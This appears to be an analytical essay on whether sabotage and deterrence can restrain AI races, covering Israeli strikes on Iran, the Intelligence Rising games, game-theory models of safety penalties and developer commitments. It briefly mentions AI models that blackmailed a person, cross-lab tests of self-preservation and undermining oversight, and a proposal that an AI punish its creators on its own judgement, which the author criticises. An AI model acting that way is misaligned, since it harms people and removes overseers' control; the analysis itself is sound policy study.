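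Israel attacked Iran openly in June 2025. Its ambassador to France said it had killed at least 14 scientists, and Abbasi was among the dead. American forces then struck three nuclear sites. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, who could no longer check where it kept some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

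The killings ended the victims' work and may also have frightened their colleagues, but the evidence about the effect on recruitment is poor and comes from interested parties. Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, *Rise and Kill First* (2018), says Israeli intelligence officials believed that frightened scientists asked to move to civilian projects. Iranian media reported that students were switching to nuclear physics. Both could be true, since experienced people with families may leave a field while angry young people enter it.

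If something similar happened at an AI project, the damage to safety would depend on who left. Suppose ten people resign out of fear from a project with 180 capability researchers and 20 safety researchers. If all ten come from the safety team, the project loses half of its safety staff and hardly any speed. If the resignations are spread evenly, it loses one safety researcher. An attacker who only wanted to slow the project down might not care which happened, even though the difference would affect everyone's risk.

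Killing AI researchers would probably delay an AI project less than killing weapons scientists would delay a weapons programme. Much of the knowledge is already public, and developers can keep copies of a trained model in several places. If AI systems come to do most of the research, losing a few people will matter even less. A state might still try it before then, or target the few people who hold an essential secret.

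### Attacks on data centres

Armed forces have attacked data centres, but apparently not to slow AI research. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Iranian media described the Bahrain attack as a response to such centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work.

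These attacks hit commercial cloud facilities and interrupted services for ordinary customers. They make it harder to claim that data centres are too obscure to be military targets. But Iran was already at war, so the strikes added little to the danger it faced. Under MAIM, a state at peace would have to risk a war to destroy a data centre, which is a much harder decision.

### Intelligence Rising

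Role-playing games let researchers observe the AI race itself, though the players risk nothing real. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two actions of any kind and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Teams can act in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. A team that deploys the most advanced kind of AI must also roll to find out whether it is safe, and a single unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone.

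The facilitators give impressions rather than exact counts:

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Stole trained models or research secrets | One of the most common events |
| Attacked the leader to stop it from finishing | "Quite a few games" |
| Invaded Taiwan, mainly over its chip factories | About a third of recent games |
| Used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Agreed to slow AI down or build it together | A few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
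| Delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The attacks on leaders are consistent with the contest experiments. In a typical case, the Chinese government and the company Tencent learned that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was close to the most advanced AI. They launched a cyberattack to stop the project or, if it had already succeeded, to steal the result. Theft was often more useful than stopping the project, because it removed the leader's advantage and gave the thief a working system.

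#### Whether safety work was a target

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that recurred across the games, and none of them is an attack on a rival's safety work or a threat against its safety researchers. Spies did approach individual researchers, but they offered bribes for secrets. Safety work still suffered, because wars destroyed data centres, deprived teams of their researchers, wiped out some of the safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy quickly. The game therefore supports the distinction drawn earlier between aim and side effect, since the players' attacks were aimed at the race and the damage to safety was a side effect.

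The game's rules make this result less surprising. One unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone, so a team that sabotaged its rival's safety work would hurt itself. The game shows that players understood this, but not that real governments would agree that one unsafe system would be disastrous for everyone.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw the leader's careful, well-funded safety efforts come to nothing because a state that was behind started a war. Its players feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on the world. In terms of the earlier model, they behaved as if *K*, the loss from domination, was large enough to justify stopping a safe project, and they were not trying to make it unsafe.

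The facilitators conclude that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement that whoever wins will let other states keep their independence. This would reduce *K* and therefore the reason to attack. They acknowledge that a state with the world's most powerful AI could break its promise. They suggest building the guarantee into the AI systems and letting other states check that it is there, but this would require states to give each other unprecedented access to their most secret work.

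#### Whether the prospect of attack restrained anyone

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how companies and governments that expected an attack in the game pooled their cyber defences and carried on, rather than slowing down as they should have if deterrence worked. The defences sometimes failed, and a theft on the last turn could put both sides in a position to deploy at once.

In the simulated races, companies spent much time persuading governments that safety was important but put off their own safety research until the end. In almost every game, someone championed safety, and the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option of waiting. No team chose to wait. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which no team had put anything into safety research in a turn when human-level AI was already within reach. One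 team later deployed a system without knowing whether it was safe, and the AI killed everyone.

These games have several limitations as forecasts. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and helped write the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to do so. The rules also assume that very powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous, as TIME notes.

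Another problem is that the games were short, with 43 of them taking almost 200 hours and averaging less than five hours each. A team that attacks on the last turn faces no consequences, like the students who stopped cooperating in their last round. Real leaders would have to govern afterwards. But if they believed that the first superintelligence would settle everything, they might also see its arrival as a last turn.

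### Exercises with officials and with language models

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise that explored how American advisers might react to such a race. Participants first learned that China planned to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted the government's help. They had to advise the president on how to respond.

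They disagreed about how to respond, depending on what they believed about the technology. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Those who worried more about danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, too fast for the government's normal procedures. Such speed would leave less time to find out whether an alarm was false.

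Participants in the exercise had trouble assessing a claim to have reached AGI, even from an American company that was asking for their help, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. This supports Jason Ross Arnold's point that governments would struggle to see a bid for dominance coming. But the exercise cannot show whether a threat would have stopped China, because the participants played only American advisers.

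Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that the White House began running exercises in 2022 to play out how the United States and China might act as AGI approached. The details of those exercises are secret.

Researchers can use language models to simulate both sides of a rivalry many times, though the available studies mostly concern war rather than AI development. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the crises. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and no model chose to concede.

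This is evidence against the idea that AI advisers would make deterrence more stable. It is weaker evidence about how people would behave, because a model has nothing at stake when it loses a simulated city, and it may write a crisis to suit a dramatic story. The models also had no safety research to protect or attack.

### How far the cases support deterrence

MAIM depends on states being willing to risk sabotaging a rival that is about to win. The evidence that they would is fairly strong when the victim is weak. Contestants target leaders, players did so in *Intelligence Rising*, and Israel attacked the nuclear programmes of three countries, none of which had nuclear weapons. But the United States and China both have them, and no case here shows one nuclear power bombing another's laboratories to stop a new technology.

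States have had mixed success in spotting a rival's project in time. Israel knew about Osirak for years, since a reactor is large and Iraq had bought it openly from France. Syria had been building its reactor for several years before Israel discovered what it was. An improvement in an algorithm would be harder to detect than a reactor because there would be far less to photograph.

Sabotage has delayed programmes by months or years, and the value of such a delay depends on what the attacker wants. If A is three weeks ahead of B in an AI race and B sets A back by three months, B would finish about ten weeks before A. A three-month delay could therefore decide the race, even though it would be a disappointing result against a nuclear programme.

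The comparison with Iran is also most misleading here. Israel was not racing Iran to build its first bomb, so Iran could believe the attacks would end if it gave up its programme. But B is building the same thing as A, so when B attacks, A has good reason to think that B wants to win and that stopping would only help B do so. For its threat to deter A, B would have to hold back its own project in a way A could see.

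The least supported premise is that the threatened side will stop. Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret after the attack on Osirak, and Iran enriched more uranium after the killing of Fakhrizadeh. Syria seems to have given up, but only after losing its reactor. These cases may make threats look less effective than they are, because a successful threat leaves no attack to study. For example, a government might quietly decide not to start a weapons programme because it expects its neighbours to bomb it.

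Sabotaging an AI project could also cause more widespread physical damage than sabotaging a nuclear programme. When Stuxnet broke centrifuges, the physical damage stayed in the building at Natanz. If B corrupted the training of A's AI and A could not control the resulting system, the damage might reach B. Israel avoided a similar risk at Osirak by attacking before the reactor started. B could likewise attack before A's final training run, but at that stage it would have the least evidence that an attack was necessary.

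## Punishing or rewarding a rival's conduct on safety

Rivals can penalise each other without physical attacks. A company can report a competitor to the authorities, refuse to share research with it or tell journalists about its accidents. Doing this when the competitor neglects safety gives it a reason to be more careful, but penalising it for being careful gives it a reason to take less care, which raises the risk for everyone.

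### Penalties for cutting corners

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models penalties for carelessness using evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. Pairs of teams race to complete a number of steps, usually 100, for a large prize. A safe team completes one step per round. An unsafe team completes *s* steps (*s* > 1), but if it wins, it has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned in an accident. The model measures success per round, so a quick win is worth more than a slow one.

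Suppose *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6, and let 1 be the value per round of winning alone at the safe speed. Leaving out the small sums that teams earn and spend along the way, each team's payoff is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here. But safe development tends to spread by itself only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Between those values, teams tend to end up developing unsafely even though they would do better if they were all safe.

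A penalty has to threaten the prize to change an unsafe team's behaviour, so an ordinary fine would hardly help. *To regulate or not* (2019), which sets out the underlying race, includes a chance that an unsafe team is caught and earns nothing in that round. In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 10,000, and an unsafe team that beats a safe one earns only about 160 from sales during the race. Even if it were caught in every round, it would lose less than 2 per cent of its total.

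Han and colleagues therefore let safe teams slow down unsafe ones. A punishing team always develops safely, but once it sees its rival act unsafely, it reduces the rival's speed and gives up some of its own. They also consider rewards, where a safe team gives up some speed to help another safe team go faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Their formulas give the accident risks above which each strategy tends to displace unsafe development:

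| Speed given up | Change in the other team's speed | Punishment works if *p* is above | Reward works if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |

In the middle row, the punishing team gives up all its speed and can never finish. Punishing still helps, because a safe team would have lost to an unsafe one anyway, and the unsafe team now needs 198 rounds to win instead of 67. The threat is fairly credible because the punisher has almost nothing to lose. A real company in second place still has customers and investors, so it would be less willing to wreck its own project.

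In the bottom row, punishing slows the safe team to 0.7 steps per round and its unsafe rival to 0.5, so the safe team wins. The unsafe team cannot retaliate in this model. If it could do so on the same terms, the safe team would make no progress and the unsafe team would win at 0.2 steps per round. A reckless company could therefore have a reason to attack a careful one that enforces safety rules, even if it doesn't mind the careful company's own precautions.

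Punishment also depends on enough teams being willing to punish. While everyone is safe, safe teams that never punish do just as well as punishers, so they can gradually replace the punishers. Unsafe teams can then return, because nobody is left to slow them down. This problem is worse with rewards, because a safe team that accepts help but gives none always does better than one that gives it.

### When penalties slow useful work

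When the risk of an accident is low, Han and colleagues count fast, unsafe development as the better outcome. If *p* is only 0.1, two unsafe teams get 0.675 each, compared with 0.5 for two safe ones. But penalties that set the target back a lot and the punisher only a little, like those in the bottom row of the table, would still make safe development spread, leaving both teams worse off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause it in their model, so they recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

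That advice assumes an accident hurts only the team responsible. Suppose both teams also lose an extra amount *L* if there is an accident. With *p* at 0.1, safe development is then better for both if *L* is more than about 1.2 times the prize. A loss of control that killed everyone would presumably be a much larger loss than that. The worry about over-regulation is therefore reasonable for a faulty chatbot but much weaker for a system that might cause a shared catastrophe.

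People may also respond to risk less than the model suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players ran a similar race with no penalties from rivals. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often if their opponent had just done so, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, seeing a rival act safely could do more for safety than the threat of a larger loss.

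### Punishing only broken promises

A company might accept penalties more readily if it had agreed to them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams that can promise each other, before their race begins, to develop AI safely. If both promise and one cheats, the other team or an outside institution slows the cheater down. A team that refuses to promise can take risks without penalty.

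Teams have a reason to promise safe development when their rivals enforce promises, because those rivals develop safely only if the other team also promises, and otherwise race unsafely. When the risk from unsafe development, *p*, is 0.6, two teams that keep their promises get 0.5 each, while a team that refuses to promise gets 0.3 because its rival stops being careful too. When *p* is 0.1, two teams that refuse get 0.675 each, so promises die out, which is the better result in this model. The system therefore works without anyone knowing the true risk in advance. It works less well if punishing a rival greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff, because some teams then promise and cheat.

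The timing of the promise matters. In their earlier paper, Han and colleagues also tested a strategy of starting safely and then copying the rival's previous move. It made no difference because the winner takes everything, and a copier facing an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up.

OpenAI adopted a rule resembling this copying strategy in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment. Such a rule could discourage rivals from cutting corners, because they would gain less by doing so. But it takes effect only after a rival has released its system, so it may not deter a developer that expects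 one release to decide the race.

The clause could also make things worse if the careful company still had a chance of winning. Suppose it has a one in three chance of winning, its own system would be perfectly safe, and its rival's would have a 60 per cent chance of causing a shared catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is then 40 per cent, but it rises to 60 per cent if the careful company copies its rival.

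### When people punish the careful

In these models, only safe teams punish, and only for unsafe behaviour. Real people are less consistent. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back less than she put in. Each player would earn 32 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

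In one version, players could see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the victim, who did not learn who had punished them. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, players mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as those who had contributed less.

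This had a large effect on cooperation. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, and were lower where players punished contributors more. The chance to punish raised contributions at least slightly in 11 of the 16 cities, but had no clear effect in the other five.

Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the most likely motive in most places. Players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next, perhaps because they assumed the contributors had punished them. Other players may have disliked people who made them look selfish, or wanted to finish ahead. A player who pays one token to take three from someone else gains two tokens relative to that person.

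Rival AI companies could have all of these motives. A company that reports its rival's accidents to regulators may provoke revenge, and one that delays a product for safety reasons makes its competitors look reckless. The wish to finish ahead is probably the most relevant, since AI companies, unlike the students, are in a race.

In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) tested a version closer to a race. Eighty people played a similar game in which the final prizes depended on rank and everyone could see how much money the others had. Allowing punishment did not increase contributions, and how much people contributed did not significantly affect how much they were punished. In the last two rounds, players with less money punished more. Paál and Bereczkei conclude that people used punishment to improve their rank. The evidence that poorer players punished more is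 stronger than the evidence that richer players were punished more, which was significant in only one round.

This suggests that a losing rival may attack a leader whether or not the leader is careful. In *Punishment*, a review of laboratory and real-world evidence, Raihani and Bshary (2019) reach a similar view. They find that people often punish to catch up with or overtake others, and that punishment often leads to retaliation.

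The experiments in the 16 cities show that people sometimes harm those whose contributions benefit them, as a project would if it attacked a rival's safety work. However, the students, like those in the sabotage experiments described earlier, were anonymous, and losing pocket money from a shared project is a very weak comparison with dying in a catastrophe.

Punishment of contributors was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak. That is some reason to worry more about rival governments, against which no court can reliably enforce its judgments, than about two companies in California. The analogy is loose, because Herrmann and colleagues compared individuals in different countries, not countries dealing with each other.

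### What developers have done

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped people do harm, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight. OpenAI (2025) published the results of its tests on Anthropic's models the same day, 27 August.

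When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each could have embarrassed the other, but Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic reported favourably on two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini. Such an exchange discourages unfair criticism, because a company that exaggerates its rival's faults can expect the same treatment. It could also discourage fair criticism if both sides prefer to avoid conflict. The stakes were low, since both companies tested models that were already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. An unfavourable report on an unreleased model could delay its launch, so companies might be less generous when testing one.

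Since then, competition has weakened at least one safety promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to require a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A rival can therefore release Anthropic from that commitment just by keeping up, without making any threat.

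Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its best models. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised to let independent auditors monitor OpenAI, as Amodei had recommended. These auditors, or embedded evaluators, would work inside the company and see more than a customer testing a finished product.

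Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance wouldn't help without a penalty for breaking it. If the companies mean what they say, they are in a trust dilemma, where assurance alone would be enough for them to slow down.

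Embedded evaluators would be much more useful in that case. With the payoffs of the earlier trust dilemma, A holds back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose A puts the chance that B is holding back at 0.4, and an evaluator then reports that B is doing so. If such evaluators would report this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, A should raise its estimate to 0.75 and hold back too.

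Altman promised to accept monitoring, which is an easier promise to keep than one to slow down, but it could still serve as a commitment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that a developer might deliberately create incentives for itself to behave in a certain way. Letting in independent evaluators makes breaking its own rules more embarrassing for a company, provided the evaluators can publish what they find and the company can't easily dismiss them.

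None of these episodes involved a threat against a rival's safety researchers. This is weak evidence that such threats don't happen, because companies would be unlikely to announce them and a frightened researcher might keep quiet. Safety researchers are also hard to assign to one side. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 helped start the public argument, had worked on safety at both Anthropic and OpenAI and accused both of gambling with people's lives.

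### Lost sales and political pressure

Company B punishes company A for being careful if it responds by doing something it would not otherwise have done, such as cancelling a partnership. If A's caution delays a product by two months and customers buy B's instead, A loses sales, but B has not punished it. The distinction matters because A could perhaps end the punishment by making peace with B, but it would keep losing sales as long as it was slower.

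Investors can have a similar effect. Martin notes that shares in AI companies fell after the calls for restraint, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The drop hurt careful and careless companies alike, but it gave every chief executive a reason to stop talking about slowing down.

Government pressure is different because a government can investigate a company or cancel its contracts. After Amodei's essay, President Trump accused him of posing as a "perfect little angel" and said that only China would benefit from a slowdown, Hindustan Times reports. Trump was publicly criticizing a developer for advocating caution, but he does not run a rival project. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected, asking why a few dominant companies should set safety standards for the world. Gomez is a competitor, but his objection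 was about who should make the rules and did not penalize anyone for being careful.

A rival could, however, use a government to punish a careful company. Lobbying officials to investigate the company costs much less than attacking its data centre, and is usually legal. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the rival wanted revenge, a commercial advantage or a sensible policy.

### Agreements before deployment

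Two states could try to settle their differences before either deploys a very powerful AI system. At a minimum, they would have to agree that neither side would deploy a system until it had shown that the system was under control, and that both would limit what their systems could be used for. Medical research and clean energy would probably be easy to agree on. Physics research would be harder because it could lead to new weapons, and neither government would accept the other using its system to spread its ideology.

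The limits on use could change how B feels about A's safety work. In the earlier example, where B would lose 150 from domination and 100 from a catastrophe, an improvement in A's safety left B worse off by 2.5. If B trusts the agreement enough to expect a loss of only 20 if A keeps control, the same improvement makes B better off by 4, so B should want A's safety team to succeed.

But as the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* acknowledged, A could break its word once it had a system that could defeat B. Any safeguard must therefore work before A deploys the system. The two states could build it together, as European countries share the CERN physics laboratory. Or A's computers could need B's permission to start a large training run, much as some nuclear weapons can't be fired without a code from a higher authority.

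These locks work only on computers that B knows about. Inspectors could look for hidden ones by tracking chip sales, electricity use and the movements of leading researchers, though tracking researchers would invade their privacy. A might still train or copy a system in an undeclared data centre. Hindustan Times mentions a proposal to attach a monitoring device to every chip sold for AI training, but this would take time to introduce and would encourage people to hide chips. The agreement is therefore most credible while advanced AI still needs very large, visible data centres. It must also be in place well before anyone is ready to deploy, because each side will find it harder to give up a lead once it has one.

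### Letting the AI punish whoever breaks the agreement

If a state or company breaks an agreement on AI and gains control of a superintelligent AI, its rivals may be too weak to punish the violator. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the AI itself should do so. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who breaks such an agreement should lose more than they gain. A future AI with roughly human values would learn of this declaration, probably from its training data, and could refuse to reward its creators for breaking the agreement or punish them.

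Suppose a company would gain 10 by breaking the agreement. If the AI enforces the declaration, it takes away this gain and imposes a further loss of *F*. Let *e* be the probability that the AI enforces it. The company expects to gain 10(1 − *e*) − *eF*, so it is deterred only if *e* is above 10/(10 + *F*). If *F* is 5, *e* has to be above 2/3.

For the AI to enforce the declaration, it must care about fairness, know about the agreement, find out that its creators broke it, and decide to act. If each of these is 80 per cent likely given the previous ones, *e* is only 0.41 and *F* would have to be above 14. A much harsher punishment could make up for a lower probability, but a friendly AI might be less willing to carry it out.

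Like Roko's argument, the proposal relies on people fearing an AI that doesn't exist yet. But it is more plausible in two ways. Its targets would know from the declaration exactly which act brings punishment. The AI also wouldn't need an unusual decision theory to follow through. It would only need to think that treachery deserves a penalty, as many people do.

The biggest weakness is that the company that breaks the agreement also trains the AI. It could build a system that obeys its owners, or train it to ignore the declaration. Manheim answers that an AI with no respect for promises would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its creators too. But an AI that breaks promises to outsiders on its owners' orders could still be loyal to its owners. If the company is confident it can build such an AI, the declaration gives it no reason to stop.

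Letting an AI decide to punish its creators would also conflict with safety work, because developers try to prevent their systems from acting against people on their own judgement, as the models that blackmailed Kyle did. Such an AI might punish the wrong people, too, since each side in a race usually says that the other broke the rules first.

Manheim claims only that his proposal would shift incentives slightly, which is reasonable. A declaration is easy to make, and even a small chance of punishment might worry someone who was undecided. The proposal also targets people who build AI in forbidden ways, so it gives no one a reason to attack careful development.

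### Competition law

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. It restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. Amodei has asked for a waiver so that the authorities would not treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion.

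David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that any company that wants to slow down can do so without permission, and he suspects that the leading companies want the government to protect them from competition. He is right that each company is free to slow down alone. But a company in a trust dilemma wants to slow down only if its rivals do too, and the law may prevent the agreement that would reassure it that they will.

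The legal risk also makes a private agreement less credible. If two companies sign a contract to delay their next training runs and one breaks it, the other can't rely on a court to enforce a contract that may itself be illegal. Joint penalties could also be illegal. One company can usually refuse to work with a reckless developer, but if all the leading companies agreed to refuse, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. The penalties that Han and colleagues model would therefore carry the least legal risk if a single company or a government imposed them.

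A narrow waiver could allow companies to agree on safety tests or on the size of training runs, but not on prices or customers. Independent evaluators could check that they kept to these limits, and a regulator could fine those that did not. But an American waiver would not bind a Chinese company. If A and B slowed down while a third developer carried on, their agreement might last only until that developer caught up.
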